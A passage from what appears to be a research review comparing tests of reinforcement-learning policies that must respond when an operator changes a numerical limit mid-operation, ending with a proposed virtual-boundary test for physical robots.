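| Tomashevskiy | Traffic conditions | Between episodes | Reward and collisions |
| Ko and colleagues | Limit, load or a second program | During continuous operation | Energy saved, cost and recovery time |
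| Georgescu and colleagues | Rate of oxygen loss | During an episode | Reward and rules met |

Ko and colleagues' test on a simulated radio network comes closest to the one described above. They changed the limit during operation, measured how long the policy took to recover, and examined an overload in which no policy could comply. But their limit applies to a long-run average over days. The other tests in the table don't change a numerical limit while the agent is running. None of the seven tests starts different policies from the same state at the moment of the change, so they can't separate how well a policy prepared for the change from how well it reacted.

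There is less evidence from physical systems. Cao and colleagues trained a controller on a real cart and pole, and Derajić tested learned safety values on ground and flying robots. Neither study tested a policy that receives a numerical limit and must respond when an operator changes it.

A researcher could test a physical robot safely by marking a virtual boundary well inside the real one and recording a violation whenever the robot crosses it. Moving the virtual boundary during a run would show how the robot responds to the change without risking a crash. The robot can't return to exactly the same state for every policy, so the researcher would need many runs from similar positions. Those runs would include delays in sensing, communication and braking, which a simulator may leave out and which could determine whether the robot responds in time.
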